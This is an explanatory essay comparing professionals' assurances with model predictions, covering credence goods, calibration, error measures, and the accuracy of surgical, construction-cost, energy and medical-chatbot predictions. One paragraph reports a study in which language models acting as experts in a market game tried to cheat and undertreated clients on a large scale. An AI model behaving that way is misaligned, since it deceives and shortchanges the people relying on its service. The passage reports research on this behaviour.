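# AI Predictions and Trust in Professional Judgment

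## What a professional's assurance offers and what a prediction offers

Physicians, architects, surveyors and lawyers sell judgments about matters that their clients cannot assess for themselves. Much of what they tell clients is *assurance*, a statement that a result will be satisfactory, such as that the operation should go well, the roof will last or the offer is fair. The professional gives no number and backs the statement with training, reputation and legal duty. A *prediction* is a model's numerical or categorical statement about an outcome not yet known, such as a cost, an energy use or a risk. Insurers and lenders have long worked with predictions. Models now also produce them for questions on which clients used to have only the professional's word, and clients often see the prediction as soon as the professional does.

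In an invented example, a couple plans to renovate a house on a budget of $400,000. Their architect has walked through it and tells them the work will be "within budget and cheap to heat." The couple also enter the address, the floor area and a list of the works into a cost and energy model, which predicts a cost of $412,300 and heating use of 63 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year. The cost estimate is $12,300 over the budget, but whether it conflicts with the architect's assurance depends on how far the model's estimates usually miss. Nobody can tell whether the heating estimate fits the assurance, because the architect did not say what counts as cheap.

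### Why clients buy on trust

A buyer can judge a chair in the shop and a restaurant meal after eating it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, drew attention to services that the buyer cannot judge properly at either point, which economists now call credence goods. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, specify that the customer can usually tell afterward whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether all of it was necessary. This problem arises when the seller knows more than the buyer and it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the work, so the garage that finds the fault also sells the repair. A second opinion helps, but it can be prohibitively expensive when the diagnosis requires an invasive procedure.

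*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways a client can lose. Undertreatment is a cheap remedy for a serious problem, overtreatment is an expensive remedy for a minor one, and overcharging is billing for work the seller never did. A dishonest seller chooses among them based on what the client can check. Suppose a driver pays only if the car runs but cannot see what the mechanic did. If a small repair is enough, a dishonest mechanic does it and bills for a large one. If the driver asks to see the replaced parts, billing for work that was never done becomes harder, and the mechanic is more tempted to replace sound parts.

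There is some evidence that professionals provide unnecessary services. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey estimating that more than half of auto repairs were unnecessary. The Swiss gap suggests overtreatment but doesn't prove it, since physicians' families may differ from other people in health and in their willingness to have surgery.

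Renovation is partly a credence good. After two winters, the couple will know their heating bill and can compare the meter reading with the model's prediction of 63 kWh. The meter will not show whether the triple glazing was worth its price or how much energy a different design would have used. A prediction makes the part of the service that is eventually measured easier to check, but the couple still depend on the architect's word for the rest.

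### What stands behind the professional's word

An assurance includes a judgment about the particular case. The architect has seen the damp on the north wall, knows which builder she would recommend and has asked how warm the couple keep their bedrooms. Claudia Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), an article on law and medical AI, distinguishes information, which any patient can now look up, from knowledge, which includes the ability to apply that information to one person's problem. Clients do not easily see that ability at work. Common Edge's *Will AI Make Architectural Expertise Easier to Misprice?*, an opinion essay on the design professions, argues that as software speeds up the drawings and simulations that clients recognize as the work, clients are likely to conclude that the expertise has become cheaper too. The essay offers no data on fees, but the same could plausibly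 happen in any service whose visible product is the smaller part of the job.

Haupt writes that a professional also owes the client a duty of care, to act competently and diligently, and a duty of loyalty, to act in the client's interest. Professionals need a license before they take on these duties and can be liable for malpractice if they breach them. She contrasts this with Dr. A.I., a health tool that answered medical questions through Amazon's Alexa under a disclaimer that its information was "for educational and informational purposes only." A worried user heard an answer much like a doctor's, but nobody had promised to act in that user's interest.

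Professionals who give an assurance risk blame and damage to their reputation if it proves wrong. An architect who depends on referrals has a reason not to say "within budget" lightly, so the phrase is informative even without a number. Professions have built similar commitments into their institutions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer list the Hippocratic Oath, its legal counterpart, and warranties as safeguards against undertreatment, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies as a safeguard against overprescribing. But the same risks encourage vagueness. Nobody can easily prove that a house is not "cheap to heat," so a careful professional may choose those words.

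*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how much liability matters to clients in a market game that lasted one round, so experts could not build reputations. Each client had a large or a small problem with equal probability and earned 10 points if an expert solved it, nothing if not, and 1.6 for staying out of the market. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and fixed only small problems; an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. Without liability, a purely selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of two posted prices. A client who pays a price *p* then gets 10 points half of the time, for an expected gain of 5 − *p*. At a price of 3, the client expects 2 points, which is better than staying out. At a price of 4, the client expects 1 point and should stay out.

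Markets with people on both sides did better than this calculation implies, because human experts were more honest than pure self-interest would predict and clients trusted them more. When large language models took the experts' role and no rule made them liable, clients approached them less often than they approached human experts. This caution was reasonable, since language models trading with one another in the same game consistently tried to cheat. One group of models, which had data from earlier human games and whose treatments were visible to clients, did attract more clients. These models set sensible prices but undertreated on a large scale. The game concerns sellers of treatments, so it bears only indirectly on a model that forecasts heating costs. But it suggests that people trust a human expert to behave decently even when nothing enforces it, and don't extend that trust to a machine.

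### When outsiders ask for numbers

Assurances work as long as clients and the public are willing to accept them. *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), by the historian of science Theodore Porter, is the best-known account of what happens when they aren't. Porter argues that experts adopt explicit, rule-bound calculation when outsiders distrust them and can demand an account of their decisions. This is a political explanation for the spread of quantitative methods, whereas the usual one is that they succeeded in physics and other fields copied them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) calls quantification "a technology of distance" because strangers can't rely on tacit judgment as a close-knit group can, and so need a procedure that gives the same answer whoever carries it out.

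In his cases, the outcome depended on how much power the experts had. In Victorian Britain, after a run of insurance failures, Parliament considered imposing standard calculations on the industry. Established actuaries testified that a sound company depends on judgment and discretion, and that state rules might produce "uniform errors" (quoted from the book by the blog Surfing Complexity). They fended off the rules. American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. Regulators worried about investors' confidence, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

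The US Army Corps of Engineers came to use cost-benefit analysis in a similar way. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorized. Railroads and electric utilities then sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation used different methods to evaluate the same dam and reached contradictory results. Their dispute lasted more than a decade, and uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another. Physicians had more prestige and kept their discretion over diagnosis, though regulators imposed statistical testing on the drugs that physicians prescribed.

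These historical comparisons cannot separate the effect of distrust from the effects of other changes at the time. Public spending on water projects also grew enormously in the 1930s, as Porter notes, and large sums attract scrutiny whether or not anyone distrusts the engineers. Still, the merits of calculation alone can't easily explain why the actuaries and the accountants differed, since both groups had much the same arguments against it.

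Porter has reservations about the bargain. Legal accounts can be badly misleading, and the auditor who could explain why generally publishes no opinion, partly because a favorable opinion that proved wrong would invite lawsuits. Numbers that officials use to judge people also invite manipulation. Porter's *Funny Numbers* (2012) follows the struggle over cure rates in nineteenth-century asylums, where the measures became something to evade and corrupt. But he does not want to return to unchecked discretion. In an interview with Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, he warned against idealizing a welfare office where a few people award benefits by their own sense of who needs them, because they may favor those close to them and neglect anyone they see as different. He would let professional discretion temper the rules. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science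 and Technology, 1997), cites the British government's complacency over "mad cow" disease, including its failure to keep a database of affected herds, as an example of private, informal regulation going wrong.

Porter's history only partly fits present-day models. His engineers calculated by written rules, so the railroads could dispute the interest rate. A model that has learned its weights from thousands of past projects gives an equally impersonal result, but the couple with the $412,300 figure may find no rule to dispute. They get the impersonality that Porter's outsiders wanted, but not necessarily the accountability.

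### What a prediction is made of

Psychologists have long contrasted "clinical" prediction, which an expert makes informally, with "mechanical" prediction, which a formula produces. Galison's *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* describes how two University of Minnesota psychologists, reviewing the literature near the end of the twentieth century, judged that defenders of the clinical method had resisted formulas for too long and, in the end, unethically. Whether or not they were right, a formula's output differs in kind from an expert's opinion, and a client needs to know what comes with it.

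The figure of $412,300 is a *point estimate*, a single predicted value. Its precision comes from arithmetic and is not evidence of accuracy. To judge accuracy, the couple need to know how far each of the model's estimates fell from the final bill on renovations that its developers had not used to build it. A developer can use those errors to construct a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the true outcome with a stated frequency. A 90% interval should contain the actual cost about nine times in ten. If the interval here ran from $370,000 to $470,000, the couple's budget would lie well inside it, and the model would give them little ground for calling the architect wrong.

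A model can also give a probability, such as a 20% chance that a project will run more than two months late. *Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the projects given that 20% risk will run that late. A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If 30% of all renovations run late, a model that assigns a 30% risk to every one is perfectly calibrated overall, but its predictions don't distinguish risky projects from safe ones.

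Both properties hold for the population of cases that the developers used to build and test the model. Suppose those cases are mostly suburban houses from the 1960s, and the couple own a brick house from 1905. The error distribution then mostly describes houses unlike theirs, and the output may not show this. The architect's knowledge of the north wall may be more useful here than the model's thousands of cases, or she may be giving too much weight to one vivid detail.

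### Following and refusing advice

*Trust* is an attitude toward a source, and *reliance* is acting on what the source says. The couple may rely on the model without trusting it, as when they set aside $412,300 because their bank insists. *Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong. The couple over-rely if they borrow based on a figure that is wrong because the model used the wrong floor area. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when they dismiss an accurate warning about cost because the architect sounded confident. Both terms depend on whether the advice is right, which people often learn only after they decide.

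Researchers who want a number for reliance often use the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If one of the owners first guesses $360,000, sees the model's estimate of $412,300 and settles on $386,000, she has moved $26,000 out of a possible $52,300, a weight of about 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it fully. The weight does not measure whether she was right to change her estimate.

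People can give the same advice different weight depending on whether they think it came from a person or from software. Suppose researchers show the $412,300 estimate to two groups of homeowners, telling one group that it came from a human surveyor and the other that it came from software. Giving the estimate less weight when it is attributed to software is called *algorithm aversion*, and giving it more weight is called *algorithm appreciation*.

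Professionals are also susceptible to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It takes two forms. The architect might act on the model's error by copying the 63 kWh into her specification although the model had the wrong windows, or she might overlook a cracked beam because the software flagged nothing. One protection is to form an *independent judgment* before seeing the model's output. If the architect writes down her own cost estimate first, the couple have two opinions to compare. Otherwise, the model's report may influence her estimate, and she may not be able to tell how much.

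An *override* is a decision by an authorized person to depart from a model's output. A bank's valuer overrides an automated house valuation when she replaces it with her own under a rule that lets her. The architect who tells the couple to ignore the $412,300 is only disagreeing with it, because the couple decide what to do with their money.

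## How accurate model predictions and professional judgments are

Researchers have compared the accuracy of professionals and formulas for more than seventy years, most thoroughly in psychology and medicine. Their results give the couple some idea of how much to trust the architect and the $412,300 figure.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a short book on whether clinicians or formulas make better predictions about people, a question that divided his profession. Such predictions include how well a student will do at college or whether a parolee will offend again. A clinician weighs the facts about a person informally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues, while a formula gives each fact a fixed weight and adds them up. Meehl collected the few studies that had tried both methods and concluded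 that they strongly favored the formula. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, credits him with making the comparison central to applied psychology and with treating the logic of clinical judgment even-handedly.

Four decades later, Meehl returned to the question with William Grove, also at Minnesota, and they reached the harsh verdict on the clinical method that Galison recounts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and reported that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the clinician. If anything, the rules of the comparison favored the humans. The philosophers Bishop and Trout explain that Grove and Meehl accepted a study only if both methods predicted the same cases and the formula had no information that the human lacked.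 The humans often had more information than the formula. In the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies that favored the clinician at no more than 5%.

Formulas have a modest average advantage over clinicians. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the studies on human health and behavior and calculated that formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to a tie. When accuracy is similar, a formula can still save money because it costs almost nothing to run once built.

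Professionals are good at gathering facts, so their disadvantage against formulas seems to come from how they combine them. A clinician may give the same symptom a lot of weight on Monday and little on Friday, while a formula's weights stay fixed. Many formulas also depend on what a professional observed and wrote down, so they replace only the last step of the professional's work. Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, professionals tend to see such exceptions too often.

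### How to measure an error

For quantities such as cost, developers often report the *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE). They take the gap between the predicted and the actual cost of each project, ignore its sign, divide it by the actual cost and average the results:

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |predicted − actual| / actual

Suppose a model predicts that three renovations will cost $200,000, $330,000 and $412,000, and they actually cost $250,000, $300,000 and $400,000. The errors are 20%, 10% and 3% of the actual costs, so the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 11%. If we keep the signs, the errors are −20%, +10% and +3%, and they average about −2%. This average measures *bias*, the tendency to miss in one direction. A model can have almost no bias and still be far off on every house, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

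Developers who choose the model with the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) tend to pick one that predicts too low, because a prediction can be 200% or 300% too high but never more than 100% too low. Low predictions hurt clients who have borrowed a fixed amount.

An assurance contains no number, so it has no MAPE, but clients could still track how often it proves correct. If the architect told 40 past clients that their projects would come in within budget, and 26 did, her assurance was correct 65% of the time. Few professionals keep such a record, and clients rarely have access to one.

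The basic check on predicted probabilities is calibration. An analyst groups cases by predicted risk, adds up the predicted risks in each group to get the expected number of events, and compares that with the number that occurred. Here is an invented example with 1,000 operations.

| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Average prediction | Expected deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
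| Low | 800 | 1% | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 150 | 6% | 9 | 9 |
| High | 50 | 30% | 15 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 | 33 |

The totals nearly match, although the model overestimated the risk for the safest patients and underestimated it for the sickest. With so few deaths, both errors could be due to chance. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a standard check in medicine, estimates how often chance alone would produce errors that large.

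Calibration doesn't measure *discrimination*, which is how well the predictions separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a model that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, so a single measure of accuracy can miss a serious fault.

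### Surgical risk

On average, surgeons and risk models overestimate deaths from heart surgery by about the same amount. *How Accurate is Cardiac Surgeons' Prediction of Operative Mortality Rate* (Oo and Chan, 2023) combined four studies with 6,795 patients. The surgeons expected an average of 6.90% of patients to die and the models predicted 6.94%, but 4.74% died. The surgeons' average hides a pattern like the one in the invented table. Compared with the models, they overestimated the danger for patients at low and moderate risk and underestimated it for patients at high risk, who have the most reason to want a warning.

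*Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, a much larger international study from 2020, covered many kinds of major surgery. Clinicians estimated the risk of death within 30 days for 17,845 patients, relying only on their judgment or on a simple grade of the patient's general health. Of these patients, 188 (1.05%) died. The clinicians were good at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a formula the researchers also tested, was not significantly better. But the clinicians' estimates were too high overall.

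Overestimating risk is a relatively easy fault to correct, because a hospital that records its surgeons' estimates can work out how much to scale them down. Until it does, a patient who is told the risk is 5% when it is 2% may refuse a useful operation.

*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes*, an earlier review, is less favorable to surgeons. It covers ten studies of mortality with 10,121 patients. Surgeons overestimated the risk in all but one of them, and risk tools did better than surgeons in six of the seven studies that compared the two. But the scores overlapped considerably, at 0.68 to 0.91 for surgeons and 0.64 to 0.98 for the tools, so a good surgeon would predict better than a poor tool. The most accurate estimates in the review came from 163 emergency operations, where anesthetists did slightly better than surgeons and deaths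 were 93% of the number they had expected.

Surgeons tend to be too pessimistic when they have to give a number, yet the phrase "the operation should go well" sounds optimistic. As a statement about survival, it would have been right for about 99 of every 100 patients in the 2020 study. It doesn't cover complications or whether surgery was the best choice. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better than chatbots such as ChatGPT at judging whether surgery is the best choice, even though the chatbots have become very good at diagnosis.

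### Construction cost

Cost estimates, by contrast, tend to be too low, and on big public projects the bias is large. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects. The forecast was too low in about nine cases out of ten, and final costs were 28% higher on average. Honest mistakes should produce overestimates as well as underestimates, so they concluded that promoters had understated costs to win approval. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the error on a house, and a couple's architect doesn't need political approval. But she has some reason to keep the first figure low, since a client who hears a high one may not hire her.

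A job can run over its estimate even when every estimator is honest. Suppose three builders price a job that will cost $400,000, and their random errors lead them to estimate $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The average is exactly right, but the owners hire the cheapest builder, and the job runs $20,000 over. Inflation and hidden problems in the walls add to overruns. So do changes the owners make, which also make it hard to tell afterward how much of an overrun was the estimator's error.

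Machine learning is now a common research approach to cost estimation. *Review of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Use for Cost Estimation* (Sadikoglu and Demirkesen, 2025) covers 75 publications and describes the methods as efficient tools that can produce accurate predictions. *Review of Supervised Machine Learning Cost Estimation Techniques for Building Projects* contrasts these methods with the low accuracy, manual data-entry errors and long preparation times of traditional estimating.

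*Transparent and reliable construction cost prediction using advanced machine learning* (2025) compares ten models on data from RSMeans, a commercial catalog of construction costs. The best was a form of gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The paper also usefully reports confidence intervals and identifies the inputs that mattered most, including formwork (the molds for concrete) and the floor area that a column or beam supports. But the catalog lists what work normally costs, so a close match shows only that a model can reproduce an estimator's reference book. Only final bills can show how often that book is wrong, and it is likely to be wrong for jobs like a 1905 house with damp walls.

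A client can ask whether the developers tested the model on catalog prices, winning bids or final bills. A model trained on winning bids will estimate too low, as the cheapest builders do, but its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) will look very low if its developers test it on other winning bids.

### Energy use and savings

Energy predictions are the easiest of the three to check, because meters eventually record how much energy a home uses. British homes need an Energy Performance Certificate (EPC) when they are sold or rented. An assessor surveys the home, and a standard calculation uses the survey to predict its energy use and rate it from A to G. The calculation follows written rules rather than learning from data, but a machine-learned model trained on certificates would inherit the calculation's errors.

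The most detailed study is the British government's *EPC Accuracy Research Project* (Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues, 2026), which used smart meters, temperature sensors and repeat surveys in more than 1,100 homes. For gas-heated homes, energy performance certificates overestimated energy use by 16.0% on average. When the researchers reran the calculation using its latest version, the actual weather, the real number of occupants and any improvements since the survey, the gap fell to 10.9%. Electrically heated homes used about 31% less energy than predicted, and nearly 47% less in December.

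The 16.0% is a bias, so positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the researchers warn that a good average doesn't validate the assumptions behind it. In summer, for example, the predicted total was about right because an overestimate of electricity use offset the gas error. Homes used 34% more gas than predicted. Since electricity cost almost four times as much as gas, a household's predicted energy total could be right while its predicted bill was wrong. Errors also offset each other across homes of different ages, because older homes lost less heat than assumed and new ones lost more.

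Cold living rooms cannot account for the whole gap, although it is often blamed on people being unable to afford to heat drafty homes properly. Few and colleagues found that G-rated homes were on average 2.5°C colder than those rated A or B, but the calculation already assumes lower temperatures in inefficient homes, and the homes were warmer than it assumed. The researchers point instead to pessimistic assumptions about old walls, too much assumed ventilation and too little assumed heat from sunshine. Assessors' mistakes had an average effect of 6%.

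Energy performance certificates overpredict energy use most in homes with the worst ratings, where decisions about renovation matter most. Few, Manouseli and colleagues (2023), in *The over-prediction of primary energy use intensity by EPCs in Great Britain*, compared certificates with smart meter readings in 1,374 gas-heated homes. According to SERL, the research lab that supplied the meter data, homes rated A and B used about as much energy as predicted, while those rated C to G used significantly less. In slides on the same comparison, Oxford Energy Network (2025) reports that predicted use was 50% higher than metered use for homes rated F and G. Metered use differed little between band C and band G.

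If a G-rated home burns only slightly more gas than a C-rated one, moving from G to C will save little gas, whatever the two certificates imply, and lower heating bills are unlikely to pay for the renovation. Direct measurements before and after retrofits also show smaller savings than predicted. *GHG SMETER summary*, a British government document, reports on homes that received insulation, heat pumps and other improvements. Before the work, the homes lost about 250 watts of heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. A model based on certificate data predicted a reduction of about 60 watts per degree, but estimates from smart meters showed about 20. On a day when it is 15 degrees colder outside than inside, the work saves about 300 watts instead of the predicted 900.

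The measurement also has problems. The method that used only meter and weather data gave plausible values for just 54% to 55% of homes, and methods that also used indoor temperatures did so for 66% to 69%. The true reduction may be some way from 20 watts per degree, but the error would have to be very large for the prediction to be accurate.

Nobody can tell in advance whether the 63 kWh figure is too high or too low, because the British calculation overestimates energy use in old houses and underestimates it in new ones, and a renovated old house has features of both. But if the couple subtract 63 from a predicted figure for the house as it stands, they will probably overstate the savings. Last winter's gas bills would be a better starting point.

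### What breaks a good average

A model trained mostly on 1960s houses may misjudge one built in 1905, and surgical models can likewise be inaccurate for new populations. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a 2026 paper on surgery for gynecological cancers, reports that general surgical risk calculators have long been inaccurate for these patients. The researchers' specialized calculator did better than the general ones at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 10%. Still, the small population made accurate prediction difficult. The data on deaths within 30 days covered 1,811 patients but only 24 deaths. The basic formula scored an AUROC of 0.702 in internal tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.385 to 0.928, which ranges from worse than chance to excellent. More complex machine learning methods did no better.

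Some models predict about as well for new patients as for the patients used to build them. *Updated risk prediction model for pancreaticoduodenectomy* describes a Japanese model for a major operation on the pancreas. Its AUROC for death was 0.759 in the patients used to build it and 0.754 in a separate group, and predicted and observed risks matched in both. Since the data came from one national database, the test shows that the model works for other Japanese patients, but not how well it would work elsewhere, such as in Brazil.

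Missing inputs also make predictions less accurate. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested two chatbots on the records of 160 patients with low back pain. Given only the patient's main complaint, ChatGPT 5.1 chose the right level of care in 75.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 84.4%. Given a full questionnaire, they reached 93.1% and 90.6%. The added information took ChatGPT from clearly worse than DeepSeek to about equal, with no change to the model. A cost model that has no input for wiring has the same weakness, because it gives the same estimate whether or not the wiring is sound.

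Predictions can also become less accurate as the world changes, which developers call *drift*. For example, a British certificate can become outdated because it stays on file after the owner replaces the boiler. In homes with a new boiler, the updates that Few and colleagues made cut the average gap from 22.1% to 9.5%, compared with a drop from 13.6% to 12.5% in all other homes. Drift may also explain part of the overestimates in heart surgery, since a formula based on older operations will predict too many deaths once care has improved. Inflation causes the same problem for cost models.

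A prediction that changes its own outcome is the hardest case to detect. Suppose a formula gives a patient a 20% risk of death. In response, the surgeon treats the patient's anemia first and books an intensive care bed, and the patient survives. If only 10% of such patients die, an auditor will conclude that the formula is too pessimistic, although 20% may have been the correct risk without the extra care. If developers then retrain the formula on these records, it will predict a lower risk for such patients, and the next surgeon may not book the bed. Something similar could happen if the couple see the model's prediction of $412,300, drop the skylight and finish at $398,000. The architect could then say that she had promised them they would stay within budget, and the model's developers would record an error of 3.6%.

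### When the public uses the model

These figures apply only if someone enters the right facts and reads the answer correctly. For medical chatbots, that person is often the patient. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

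In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues. It measured how much accuracy is lost when people use language models for medical advice. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

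When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

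In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, largely because participants hadn't given them enough information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants also left out correct conditions that the models had suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

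The models made mistakes too. Two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants in this study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the paper appeared. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether people will get better answers from them. They have reason for doubt, because a model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with it on the same topic. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than the real participants, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition.

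*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for a stage that tests of these models leave out. Patients find it hard to select their symptoms and put them in order, but test cases present symptoms with this already done. The paper also describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. When the case description included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly toward less urgent care.

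Ramaswamy and colleagues also reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies, a figure that drew wide attention. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that this figure came from 33 of 64 responses, all to variations on four cases of asthma and diabetic crisis. They gave the earlier study's 60 basic cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original exam-style instructions, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time.

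A model's measured error rate in triage depends partly on the format of its answers and how the tester grades them. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 trials when it could answer freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to reply with a single letter. In the 60-case test, however, free answers scored slightly lower than the original format. On the four emergencies, 50% of free answers appeared to recommend too little urgency, compared with 17% under the original instructions. All of the free answers marked as not urgent enough had advised same-day care, which the scoring scale grouped with "within 24 to 48 hours."

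The accuracy of older tools also varies too widely to give as a single figure. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, reports accuracy from 11.5% to about 90% for symptom-checking apps.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on written cases without involving patients, so their results cannot show whether newer models have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues measured. A Chinese trial comes closer to testing this. According to its registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), researchers in Wuhan planned to have 6,360 members of the public work through 48 short medical cases with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Each participant answers first unaided and then with the tool, so the trial can show how many wrong answers participants correct with the tool and how many right answers they change to wrong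 ones. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration, last updated that November, contains no results.

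## Why precise and fluent outputs are trusted beyond their accuracy

Clients rarely see a model's error rate. The couple planning the renovation see a figure, $412,300, and perhaps a paragraph explaining it. They have to judge from these how accurately the model can estimate the cost of their house. A precise figure and a fluent explanation both affect how much people trust an output, but neither is good evidence that the output is accurate.

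### What listeners infer from digits

Someone who says that a town is 20.85 miles away seems more likely to have measured the distance than someone who says 21. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this inference in 2014, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two of their experiments. In one, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, and rated the people who gave more digits as more confident. In the other, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which some audience members suggested round prices such as $60 and others suggested more precise ones such as $63. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, when the players chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred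 those who had given more precise prices.

It is reasonable to treat precision as a sign of accuracy when an estimate comes from a person, because people round when they are unsure. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analyzed estimates that people gave when they were uncertain of the answer. Estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and the people who gave them tended to be more confident. The number of significant figures also helped to predict accuracy beyond what people's own confidence ratings could.

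A cost-estimating program prints its total to the nearest hundred dollars because a developer chose that format. It would print $412,300 whether its estimates usually miss by 2% or by 40%. If the architect had said "$412,300," the couple could reasonably assume that she had priced the job item by item. They may assume the same about the program, because the assumption is usually right about people.

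Consumers seem to respond to precise numbers from an AI much as they do to precise numbers from a person. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies comparing precise and imprecise versions of information from an AI. Participants evaluated the precise versions more favorably and expressed stronger intentions to act on them. Three of the studies found statistical evidence that trust accounted for the effect, with the precise format raising trust and higher trust going with better evaluations. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the information was and how good the recommended products were. But the couple can't learn how accurate the model is for their house until the builder sends the final bill.

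### When extra digits backfire

More precise numbers don't impress everyone. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) counted 49 published studies of precise prices in negotiation, all of which found that a more precise opening price pulled the other side's offers closer to it. Because almost all of the participants in those studies were amateurs, Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 people, including professionals who negotiate over houses, jewelry, cars and salaries.

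In an experiment on house prices, researchers recruited 223 real-estate agents, with an average of 17 years of experience, and 230 people from other occupations. Everyone read a detailed listing for the same house, but the asking price varied from €980,000, with two significant digits, to prices such as €978,781.63, with eight. Participants then made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay. Among amateurs, this maximum rose by about €30,000 with each extra digit. Among agents, it rose at first and then fell. The researchers' fitted curve for agents peaks at roughly €724,000 with about five digits, compared with €641,000 for the round price and €616,000 for the eight-digit one. The exact shape is uncertain, since the test for a difference in curvature between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = .067).

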